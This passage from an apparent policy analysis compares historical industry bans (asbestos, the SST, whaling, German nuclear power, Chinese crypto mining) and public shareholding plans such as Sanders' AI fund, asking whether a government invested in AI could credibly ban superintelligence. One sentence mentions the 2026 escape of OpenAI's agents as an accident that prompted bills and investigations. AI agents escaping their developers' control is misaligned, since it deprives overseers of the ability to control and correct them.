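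The 2018 federal ban covers the import, sale and use of asbestos but not mining (Canada Gazette, *Prohibition of Asbestos and Products Containing Asbestos Regulations*, 2018). The government expected it to cost the building and car trades and its own departments about $34 million, and most of the affected businesses supported it. Canada accepted a ban once it cost little, but while the mines were running it had opposed even a requirement to get importing countries' consent before exporting asbestos. This is good evidence that a government's stake in an industry delays a ban, although promotion of the industry and local jobs seem to have mattered more than share ownership.

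### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a faster-than-sound airliner, the supersonic transport (SST). He told Congress that the government's share of the cost would never exceed $750 million, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The Federal Aviation Agency both ran the programme and regulated aircraft safety. Boeing won the contract to build the plane, which was meant to compete with the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde.

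By March 1971 the US supersonic transport programme had cost $860 million. According to Papers Past's *Supersonic flight*, a New Zealand newspaper article from the time, cancelling it would raise the total to about $1.1 billion because the government would have to pay off its contractors. The Nixon administration asked for another $134 million to continue work on two prototypes, but the Senate refused on 24 March by 51 votes to 46 (LCV's *SST*, 1971). Supporters tried again in May, and the Senate struck out another $85.3 million by 58 votes to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

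Cancelling the program saved little at first. Boeing would have needed at least another $500 million to get both prototypes into the air, according to Gizmodo, while cancellation cost about $240 million. Congress therefore gave up two aircraft to save perhaps $260 million, plus whatever it would later have spent on production. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink. Legislators who gave much extra weight to past spending or visible losses would probably have paid to finish the prototypes.

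Since 1963, costs had risen far above Kennedy's limit, and economists had come to doubt that airlines would buy enough planes. The environmental movement had grown quickly, and people disliked the sonic boom, the loud bang that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. Scientists warned that a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. *Advice and Dissent* quotes Senator Barry Goldwater accusing the critics of using the same scare techniques as opponents of the hydrogen bomb.

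The SST was also easier to cancel because Congress, rather than its promoters in the White House and the aviation agency, controlled the money. This fits the institutionally mediated view, which holds that the strength of the conflict depends on how the state divides its roles.

Congress did not ban supersonic airliners, however. Boeing remained free to build one with private money and chose not to. In 1973, the aviation regulator banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. By then there was no American supersonic airliner to protect, and the rule mainly hurt Concorde. For the next half century, no American manufacturer had much to gain from ending the rule. In June 2025, with American startups developing supersonic aircraft again, Trump ordered the regulator to repeal it.

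#### Why Concorde survived

Britain and France kept developing Concorde despite the same noise, the same rivals and equally poor commercial prospects. Their 1962 treaty to build it together had no exit clause. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964 but feared that France would take it to the International Court of Justice. Only the two countries' state-owned airlines bought the plane, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003.

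The treaty was probably not the only reason, since both governments also wanted to protect jobs and national prestige. But it shows that an international commitment can bind a state to supporting an industry as firmly as to restricting one. The American programme for exporting AI packages to allies could have a similar effect if it leads to long contracts for future models.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which most whaling countries had joined, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Members could exempt themselves by objecting, and Japan did. The United States then pressured Japan through its control of fishing grounds that Japanese boats relied on. In a November 1984 deal, Japan agreed to drop its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988, as Skadden's *Japan's Whaling Plans Risk Int'l Trade Pushback* (2019) describes. A senator briefed on the deal called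 it the best the United States could get, according to the State Department's *Night Note to President Reagan*.

Japan ended commercial whaling as promised but kept hunting under the whaling convention, which lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan began issuing these permits as its commercial hunt ended, and the fleet sold the meat. In April 1988 President Reagan responded by barring Japan from fishing in American waters, the strongest sanction possible under one of two relevant laws, according to the announcement (Reagan Library, 1988). But Japan's fishing quota there had already fallen to zero that year, so the penalty cost it almost nothing. Reagan held back a harsher penalty, a ban on Japanese fish imports.

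Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over Japan's Antarctic whaling programme. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled that the programme did not qualify as whaling for scientific research. The judges criticised Japan for letting the need for income from whale meat influence how many whales it planned to kill, according to Eco-Business' *Whaling in the Antarctic*. Japan stopped the programme and soon announced a new one.

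The hunt was also losing money. The campaign group IKAN found that the government had spent 2.28 billion yen (about $29 million) from the 2011 tsunami recovery budget on stabilising research whaling (*Disaster Recovery Funds Used to Cover the Research Whaling Debts*, 2013). In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the commission and resume commercial whaling in its own waters, although demand for the meat was plummeting, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018). It gave up the Antarctic hunt at the same time.

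A state can defend an industry for decades with almost no financial stake in it, as Japan did with whaling. Money alone is therefore not enough to measure a conflict of interest. The whaling industry was tiny beside Japan's economy, and closing it would have saved the treasury money. Japan's government seems to have acted more out of attachment to national tradition, resentment of foreign pressure and fear that limits on fishing would come next.

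The research exemption matters more for superintelligence than the subsidy does. The Sanders and Casar bill does not make clear whether government laboratories must obey the ban, and a state could claim that its own work was safety research. Japan killed far fewer whales under its research permits than commercial fleets had. But an exemption for a superintelligence laboratory would allow it to build the system, which supporters of a ban consider dangerous even if it is never sold.

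### Germany's nuclear exit

In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. By that summer the same government had persuaded parliament to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. The law set fixed closing dates and offered the owners no compensation (Páez-Salgado, *A Battle on Two Fronts*, 2021).

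Germany's federal government owned little of the nuclear industry, but in December 2010 the state of Baden-Württemberg paid about €4.7 billion for 45 per cent of EnBW, a power company with four reactors. The Fukushima accident happened three months later, and an election then brought the Greens to power in the state. The new premier supported Germany's exit from nuclear power despite the loss to the state's company.

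Baden-Württemberg is the clearest case here of a government accepting a ban while holding a large and recent equity stake, although the decision was mainly federal. The premier's party had campaigned against nuclear power since its founding, and a different government had bought the shares. EnBW could also keep selling electricity from other sources, whereas a company that exists to build superintelligence would lose its purpose.

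#### Sweden's claim

Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall held half of one German nuclear plant and two-thirds of another. In 2012 it brought a €4.7 billion claim against Germany under an international investment treaty, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. It also sued in the German courts, and Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* points out that the Constitutional Court twice found that the phase-out law discriminated against it, because its competitors could use their remaining production rights in other plants and it could not.

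Germany settled in March 2021. According to Clean Energy Wire, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, 30 per cent of its claim, and three German companies shared about €1 billion. The total was roughly €29 for each person in Germany. In return, the companies dropped their cases, and the closing dates stayed the same.

The Swedish government's investment therefore made the ban more expensive but did not stop it. Compensation may even have helped, because it gave the owners a reason to stop fighting. Compensation would be harder to agree on for a superintelligence ban. An investor in a power station can base a claim on the electricity the plant would have produced, but nobody can say how much a superintelligent system would have earned, and its investors would presumably claim a very large sum.

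Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, about three and a half months late, because Russia had cut gas supplies to the country. By then the ban had outlasted Merkel's time in office and survived an energy crisis, a better record than most of the arrangements in this section.

### China's closures of 2021

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to a shared record of payments, and earn new coins when they win. Mining uses a lot of electricity. China had 75 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2019 and just over half in January 2021, according to fDi Intelligence. Several western provinces had welcomed miners as buyers of surplus power.

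In the spring of 2021 China's central government decided to stop cryptocurrency mining. One province after another ordered mines to close, and Sichuan gave officials a week to close them, according to The China Project's *China’s private cryptocurrency sector effectively quashed after Sichuan mining ban*. In September the NDRC, the planning ministry that now coordinates China's AI Plus plan, joined other bodies in issuing a national notice against mining, as Forkast (2021) reports.

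Global Bitcoin mining capacity fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and China's measured share reached zero in July. Much of the industry then moved to other countries, and the American share rose from 16.8 per cent in April to 35.4 per cent in August.

Mining also returned to China in secret. Even with its powers of surveillance, the government could not keep this profitable use of computers out of the country. By January 2022 China again had about 21 per cent of the world's mining capacity, mostly in small, scattered sites that often used off-grid electricity, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Some miners had probably never stopped and had disguised their location.

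In one respect, a ban on superintelligence might be easier to enforce than a ban on cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so their owners can spread them among sheds and basements. Training a leading AI model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which favours large sites that inspectors can find. Enforcement would get harder if developers learned to train strong models on scattered machines.

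China closed private tutoring companies the same summer. On 24 July the Communist Party and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit, and barred them from raising money on stock markets. They wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents. According to the education ministry, the number of classroom tutoring companies fell within months from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people.

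#### Do these cases count?

China's closure of cryptocurrency mines and private tutoring companies is evidence of what the state can do, but weak evidence that it would act against its own interests. Private investors owned most of both industries and bore most of the losses. Closing the mines helped the central government meet its energy targets and control the flow of money, and closing the tutoring companies supported its family policy. Some provinces lost electricity sales, but they could not overrule the central government.

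AI is in the opposite position, because the NDRC has a growth target to meet and Chinese leaders treat AI as important to national power. If they decided that superintelligence threatened the Party's control, they could evidently act within weeks, but the events of 2021 don't show how likely they are to decide that.

### The cases side by side

The table describes each industry at the time of the main decision. A "foreign rival" is a country that would gain if the state stopped. The last row adds superintelligence for comparison, with the United States as the main example.

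| Industry | State's stake | Substitutes | Foreign rivals | Visible harm | Change of government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Canada | Large in the 1980s, almost nothing by 2018 | Yes | Yes, other exporters | Many cancer cases | Yes, in Quebec and Ottawa | Banned after the mines closed |
| SST, United States | $860m spent, plus prestige | Ordinary jets | Yes | Sonic booms, feared ozone damage | No | Congress ended funding |
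| Concorde, Britain and France | Large, plus a treaty | Ordinary jets | Yes | Noise | Yes, in Britain | Kept |
| Whaling, Japan | Small subsidies, plus prestige | Other food | Few | Falling whale numbers, far from most voters | Yes, in 2009, without effect | Continued under an exemption |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Small for the federal government, large for one state | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Few | An accident abroad | Only in that one state | Banned and closed |
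| Crypto mining, China | Small | Other uses for the power | Yes | Energy use and financial risk | No | Banned, partly returned |
| Tutoring, China | Small | Schools | None | Cost and stress for families | No | Mostly banned |
| Superintelligence | Large promoter role, growing shareholdings | Today's AI for most civilian uses | Yes, with military stakes | None yet from superintelligence itself | Congress changes hands in January 2027 | Undecided |

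The explanation that best fits the bans is that the governments had only a small stake left in the industries. Canada, the German federal government and China all had little to lose when they acted. The exceptions are Congress, which gave up a large investment in the supersonic transport, and Japan, which kept a small one in whaling. Prestige may explain Japan's choice, but Congress gave up the supersonic transport despite its prestige, so prestige doesn't explain these decisions in general.

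Every industry in the table had substitutes, so substitutes can't explain the differences. The United States stopped the SST and China closed its mines despite foreign rivals. But a country that bought its airliners from France would have lost money and pride, not a war, whereas officials see losing the race for superintelligence as far more dangerous. A change of government helped in Canada but did not help opponents of Concorde or Japanese whaling.

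These seven cases prove very little, because five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Seven cases could not separate the factors' effects even if the entries in the table were exact. The cases are also famous ones, chosen because something dramatic happened. A fair sample would include industries that no state with a stake seriously tried to ban, such as cigarettes sold by state-owned companies, and would almost certainly show fewer bans. States have also given up biological weapons programmes that they owned outright, though these had no paying customers.

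Even in the pattern that fits best, cause and effect may be reversed. Other countries' restrictions destroyed much of the market for Canadian asbestos, so Canada had less to lose from its own ban. If AI works the same way, the first bans will come from countries with little to lose, and invested states will follow after the industry has shrunk. A crash in AI shares might have a similar effect, though it might also lead governments to rescue the companies.

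States could see the harm from most of these industries before they banned them. Canadian doctors could count asbestos victims, and Germany had seen the meltdowns at Fukushima. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone, so a ban would have to come before the harm. Its supporters therefore need either a convincing prediction or a frightening accident that people survive. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was such an accident, but so far it has led to bills and investigations rather than a prohibition.

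The supersonic transport (SST) is the closest precedent, because Congress stopped it before any of its planes had flown, partly because of predicted harm. Congress did so by refusing to fund it. Private investors finance most of the work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a vote against public funding would not stop that work. A government that funded the research, or held enough voting power in a developer, could halt the work without first passing a ban.

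## Public shareholding as a way to slow AI companies down

A government that owns enough of an AI company can make it slow down without passing a law. This is the strongest reply to the conflict argument, and it extends to AI the interest alignment view that some researchers hold about tobacco. A regulator needs a statute that forbids the work, evidence that the company is doing it, and a case that survives appeal. An owner with enough votes can appoint directors who see the company's plans early and refuse to pay for a larger model simply because they think it is too risky.

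State ownership might also reduce lobbying. The private buyers of state tobacco companies fought health laws hard. A state that controlled an AI developer could tell it to stay out of the debate over a ban. Any remaining private shareholders could still lobby, but without the company's money and staff.

To slow an AI company down as a shareholder, a government needs a controlling stake or close to one. The US government has promised to vote most of its Intel shares as the directors recommend, and Singapore's GIC has less than 1 per cent of the general vote at Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger holding.

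### The Sanders fund

Sanders introduced his fund bill on 18 June 2026, eleven weeks before he announced the superintelligence ban. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares but own only half the company.

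The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI work from the rest. The separation rules, read literally, might also force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic.

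A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and cast all the votes. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate majorities, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in the companies. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill doesn't rank these goals. Its directors could put these goals ahead of a company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

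Sanders wrote in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the government would use its votes to block harmful decisions. When the bill later came out, he told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

#### What half the votes can do

Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to force one through. The fund could elect as many directors as its shares allowed, usually about half the board. An evenly divided board could not approve a new data centre, but it also could not dismiss the chief executive or cancel a training run already approved. Existing projects would therefore continue unless some of the private owners' directors agreed to stop them. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over 60 per cent of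 its shares, which would give the government a majority.

The bill might slow AI more by acting as a tax on new shares than by giving the government votes. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. If OpenAI raised $10 billion by selling shares, its value would rise by $10 billion, and the government, which would always own half the company, would gain $5 billion. That gain would come at the private owners' expense, so they would have a strong reason to sell fewer shares or to borrow instead.

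Companies often say that they can't stop because their rivals would carry on. A shareholder in all of them could solve that problem by holding them back together, but the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. This would make an industry-wide slowdown harder to arrange. If, in the same month, the commission stopped both OpenAI and Anthropic from training stronger models, other shareholders could plausibly sue. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the clause, because the government's directors at every company would have the same goals. Congress could remove the legal uncertainty by adding an exception for safety.

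The fund would also miss some of the companies that a superintelligence ban has to cover. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to build superintelligence before selling anything else. A company that followed that plan might not take in $200 million until it was too late. The fund would also exclude foreign developers. A state would need a law to forbid the work to everyone in the country, because public shareholding can slow only the companies in which the state owns shares.

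### Who would lose if the shares fell?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says a 5 per cent yearly dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The bill does not guarantee this payment, because Congress would decide each year how to divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care.

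It is also unclear where the $350 billion would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many of them don't make a profit. Private owners would receive the same dividend on each share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in all. Large American companies typically pay about 1 per cent of their value in dividends each year. At that rate the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

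Commissioners who wanted to deliver the full $1,000 would have to press companies to pay out cash that they now spend on chips and data centres. That would probably slow AI down. But it would also make the commissioners want the companies to make large profits, which a ban could reduce.

The fund would hold half the AI companies' shares, so it would lose value if share prices fell. The press release claims that in that case "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true in the narrow sense that the government would pay nothing for the shares, so it couldn't lose its purchase money, and the bill forbids it to rescue a failing company with money from the fund.

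If the fund is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion. A ban that cut their value by 30 per cent would cost shareholders $4.2 trillion, including $2.1 trillion for the fund. The yearly payout would fall from $350 billion to $245 billion, but people would notice this gradually because the bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over that year. A ban halfway through the year would cut that year's payout by about 15 per cent and the next year's by the full 30.

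### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI prefers a much smaller public stake. Its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a share in growth from AI. American Action Forum cites reports that the company could donate some of its shares to start the fund. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the industry, but said he could not support a 50 per cent stake.

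According to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware, Altman proposed that every leading American developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays each resident a dividend. The discussions were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

Published values for a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI differ widely because the company's valuation has risen quickly. Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake*, put the stake at $15 billion, using a $300 billion valuation that was already well out of date. Tom's Hardware calculated $42.6 billion from the company's March funding round. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, wrote that investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion by November, which makes 5 per cent worth $62.5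 billion. The same share of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at its offer price.

President Trump likes the idea of a public stake but wants companies to give it voluntarily. In June 2026 he said he had spoken to all of them about making the public a partner in AI, and that if Americans benefited from it, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials have considered putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part in the proposal, although the company had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

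Neither plan has got far. Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in early 2025, but OpenAI and the Trump administration still had not agreed on terms in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that no details were public as of July, and no agreement seems to have followed. Sanders' bill had one sponsor and had not moved since the day he introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

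If the bill passed, companies or their shareholders might also challenge it under the Constitution. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI rests on a public resource too, because developers trained their models on humanity's collective writing, art and code.

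### Votes and dividends

A government with a larger stake has more votes to stop AI companies, but it also loses more in dividends if they stop. The table compares Sanders' fund with a 5 per cent stake in the same $14 trillion industry. It assumes, generously, that both could pay out 5 per cent of their value each year and, as before, that officials count each dollar the state loses as $1.50.

| | Government owns 50% | Government owns 5% |
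|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $7 trillion | $700 billion |
| Loss if prices fall 30% | $2.1 trillion | $210 billion |
| Yearly payment per person before the fall | $1,030 | $103 |
| Yearly payment per person after the fall | $720 | $72 |
| Bias against a ban | $1.05 trillion | $105 billion |
| Votes | Half | 5% at most |

The larger stake creates ten times the bias, but it is the only one that would let a government block anything. A government with 5 per cent would have a modest reason to protect AI companies and almost no power over them. OpenAI's offer is therefore worse for supporters of a ban than the small bias suggests.

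CEPR, a left-leaning American think tank, wants companies to pay their corporation tax in non-voting shares, mainly because shares are harder to hide from the tax authorities than profits. This would give the government income from the companies without control over them. An American version of China's golden shares could instead give a safety agency a veto over large training runs without paying anyone a dividend, though voters might find that less appealing than a $1,000 payment.

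Norway reduces its dependence on any one industry by spreading its oil money across thousands of companies. Sanders' fund could not diversify this way, because selling its AI shares would mean giving up their votes. A government that wants control through ordinary shares has to keep much of its money in the industry it may need to restrict.

#### What voters would notice

A yearly payment could make voters feel the state's losses. With the larger fund, a ban that cut share prices by 30 per cent would cost a family of four about $1,240 a year, compared with about $120 with the smaller one. If OpenAI alone gave up 5 per cent, the whole payment would be about $9 a person.

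Alaska's experience suggests that voters defend such payments. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the state's dividend by about half to save money, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it. Yet Alaskans have also tolerated large swings in the payment. According to Sanders' bill, it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the following year, a far bigger drop than a ban would probably cause. Voters may mind a cut more when they can blame a politician for it, and they would know which politicians had voted for a superintelligence ban.

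The government could compensate people for the loss. Restoring the original payment would cost $105 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of federal spending. That is affordable, but Congress would have to find the money while investors and AI workers were also asking for help.

### Would part-ownership make the government softer?

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think his method would backfire. They argue that if Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double in value, so fund managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also think AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect friendly policies worth more than the shares they give up.

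Ethan Zuckerman makes a similar point about OpenAI in Prospect, suggesting that 5 per cent could be a bargain if it insured the company against regulation or led Washington to ban Chinese rivals. Whether it would be a bargain depends on how much protection the shares bought. Suppose investors see a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cut OpenAI's value by 30 per cent, so they keep 85 per cent of that value on average. After giving away 5 per cent of the shares, they would break even only if the chance of the law fell to 35 per cent. A payment of $9 a person is unlikely to lower the chance that much, but the goodwill of a president who likes to boast about the government's investments might.

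Altman had first proposed a government stake more than a year before the offer became public, so Washington's delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model can't have been the original motive. The timing looks suspicious because the offer became public days after that delay, according to Tom's Hardware.

The forum post *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* uses Norway as a counterexample to the conflict argument, but critics of the proposed fund cite Norway too. Sanders and Schneier say that dependence on oil has held back the country's climate policy, and Zuckerman notes that it still licenses drilling in the Arctic. Neither side's evidence is very informative about the effects of shareholding, because Norway would depend on oil for jobs and taxes even if its fund owned no oil shares.

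Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI and build public models. With a tax on data centres' electricity, the government would still lose money if a ban reduced computing, and it would get no shareholder votes. A public model would make the state a developer, which would conflict with a narrow ban if the model tried to match OpenAI's best. Their example, the Swiss model Apertus, wouldn't conflict with such a ban because it is well behind the leading systems.

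### Who would hold the votes?

A government that can order a company to slow down can also order it to speed up. CEPR objects that a public fund would give Trump more power over AI, citing a Supreme Court ruling that it says lets him put anyone he wants in charge of every government agency except the Federal Reserve. The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but that protection might not survive the ruling.

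The president would still have to choose new commissioners from Congress's lists and win the Senate's approval. But the threat of dismissal alone might influence how commissioners voted. Trump wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, so a commission that followed his wishes would be more likely to push for it than to block it.

This seems a more serious problem than the financial incentive. The forum post agrees and warns that a badly designed fund could concentrate power in a small group, especially if the president had more influence over it than Congress. It also argues, more hopefully, that people who no longer feared corporate domination would have more attention for other dangers, including extinction. But they might just as easily stop worrying about AI altogether.

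David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects from the right that public ownership would speed up "corporate-government fusion". He fears a government AI that could watch citizens and shape what they believe. If he is right that governments would be tempted to use AI this way, a state that owned half of a developer would have one more reason to exempt it from a ban.

### The Nordic alcohol monopolies

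Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland show that a state can own a profitable business for decades and still limit its sales. In each country, a state company runs nearly all the shops that sell spirits and most wine to take home. Sweden's Systembolaget closes on Sundays, offers no bulk discounts and isn't required to maximise profit. Private shops would have a strong incentive to stay open longer and sell more.

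Who runs these companies probably matters as much as who owns them. In Sweden, Norway and Finland the health ministry oversees the monopoly, so the officials in charge of the shops also have to deal with the effects of drinking. Sanders' commission would belong to the Treasury, the department that would find its dividends most useful. If the aim is to slow AI down, it would be better for a safety agency to hold the shares.

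Until 2008 Sweden also owned the maker of Absolut vodka, which sold as much as it could abroad. A later government can loosen the limits, as Finland did in 2024 when it let grocery shops sell stronger beer and other fermented drinks. The alcohol monopolies are a good model for a state that wants AI companies to move more slowly, but they only try to sell less of a legal product, and none has had to close its main business.

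### Living on AI revenue

A public fund could make both the state and its citizens depend on AI. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a related danger, which they call the "intelligence curse". In some states, the government gets most of its money from oil and has little need to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine argue that if AI replaces most human work, governments and companies everywhere will be in the same position, because their wealth will no longer come from people's labour.

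The forum post presents a public fund as a good answer to this problem, since people who could no longer earn a living would still receive an income. But that income would depend on the government continuing to pay it, and oil states can pay their citizens generously without giving them much power. A right to vote on how the fund used its shares might protect people better than the payments would.

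The danger is small at the fund's starting size. A payout of $350 billion would cover about 5 per cent of federal spending, and taxes on wages would cover far more. But if AI companies became ten times as valuable, the payout would be $3.5 trillion, half of today's spending. A ban that cut their value by 30 per cent would then cost the public budget more than $1 trillion a year, when people had lost their jobs and most needed the money. A state that intends to ban superintelligence therefore has a reason to do so before it relies on the revenue.

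### Can the fund and the ban work together?

Sanders' two bills have compatible aims but conflicting financial effects. Both use the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the fund would own half of many of the companies whose work the ban bill would pause. In his essay, Sanders promised that the fund's benefits would grow if AI companies grew "as rapidly as many analysts expect". Some of that expected growth presumably comes from systems he now wants to ban.

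The order in which Congress passed the fund and the ban would make a large difference. If the fund came first, people would receive $1,030 a year and then lose about $310 of it when the ban passed. If the ban came first and cut the companies' value by the same 30 per cent, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and pay about $720 a year. People would end up with the same amount either way, but with the ban first, no one would see their payment fall, and Congress would vote on the ban while the government owned almost no shares in the companies.

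A government that passed the ban first would still be tempted to repeal it, because the fund would gain $2.1 trillion from repeal if prices recovered fully.

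## What would make an invested state's ban credible

After a state bans superintelligence, every later government has to decide whether to keep the ban. The ban is a credible commitment if others expect the state to keep it because breaking it would be hard or would hurt the state. A state that has invested in AI has more trouble convincing them because it would profit from repeal.

### Why governments break sensible promises

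A government can abandon a good plan without being short-sighted or dishonest, as Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once people live there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders can predict this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

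In a simplified form of their model, x is what people do first, π is the policy the government chooses later, and S(x, π) is how well society does. People choose x based on the policy they expect, so a government planning ahead should pick the π that maximises S(x(π), π), which includes the policy's effect on x. But by the time the government acts, x is already fixed, so it maximises S(x, π) and ignores that effect.

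After a ban, AI developers would face the same choice as the builders on the flood plain. Suppose keeping a research team and spare chips ready would cost a developer $10 billion, and would earn it $100 billion if the state repealed the ban. This is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of repeal is above 10 per cent. If several developers do this, repeal becomes more tempting, because the country could resume work at once. A state that still owns AI shares gives developers a reason to expect repeal, and so may help to bring it about. Kydland and Prescott point out that a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. The equivalent for AI would be a ban that also covered preparations.

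North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* describes two kinds of credibility that the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished in 1991. A promise has motivational credibility if its maker still wants to keep it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if its maker has no choice, like Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. A government that truly fears superintelligence has motivational credibility. To gain imperative credibility, it would have to give somebody else the power to stop it from breaking the ban.

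English kings had neither kind when they borrowed money. In 1604 and 1605 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the people with money to lend, to change the terms of its agreements. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports that government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

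North and Weingast doubt that a good reputation is enough, because a ruler whose survival is at stake stops caring much about the future. A standard formula shows why. Suppose a state gains G at once by breaking a promise but loses L in every later year, and it values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. It will keep the promise if L × δ/(1 − δ) is greater than G. When δ is 0.95, the future losses are worth 19 times L today. When δ falls to 0.5, as it might for a government that fears losing a war, they are worth only L. A superintelligence ban that rested on reputation would therefore be weakest during a confrontation with a rival, when a government would most want a new weapon.

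Requiring several bodies to agree to a repeal doesn't always help either. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that whether extra vetoes make a government's promises more credible depends on the structure of partisan interests. A veto protects a ban only if its holder wants the ban to last. Repeal in the United States normally requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president, but if a public fund paid every voter an AI dividend, all three might favour repeal.

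Safeguards that convince people at home that a ban will hold may do little to convince a rival state. Citizens and companies can challenge an exemption in court, and citizens can vote against a government that weakens the ban. A rival state can do neither, and it has more to fear from secret work on superintelligence than from open repeal.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The usual domestic safeguard, which most large governments have not adopted for AI, is to take regulation away from the body that promotes the industry. The best-known example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It first tried weaker forms of separation, dividing the two functions internally in 1961 and moving them to different sites in 1963, but critics still complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax.

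President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission on 11 October 1974, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at two of its successor agencies. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, supporters of nuclear power wanted this separation as much as the technology's critics did. The supporters presumably thought people would trust the industry more if its regulator had no other job. Separation can therefore help an industry grow, and support for it does not imply support for a ban.

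The separation has also weakened. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that its rules would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner and ordered the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months.

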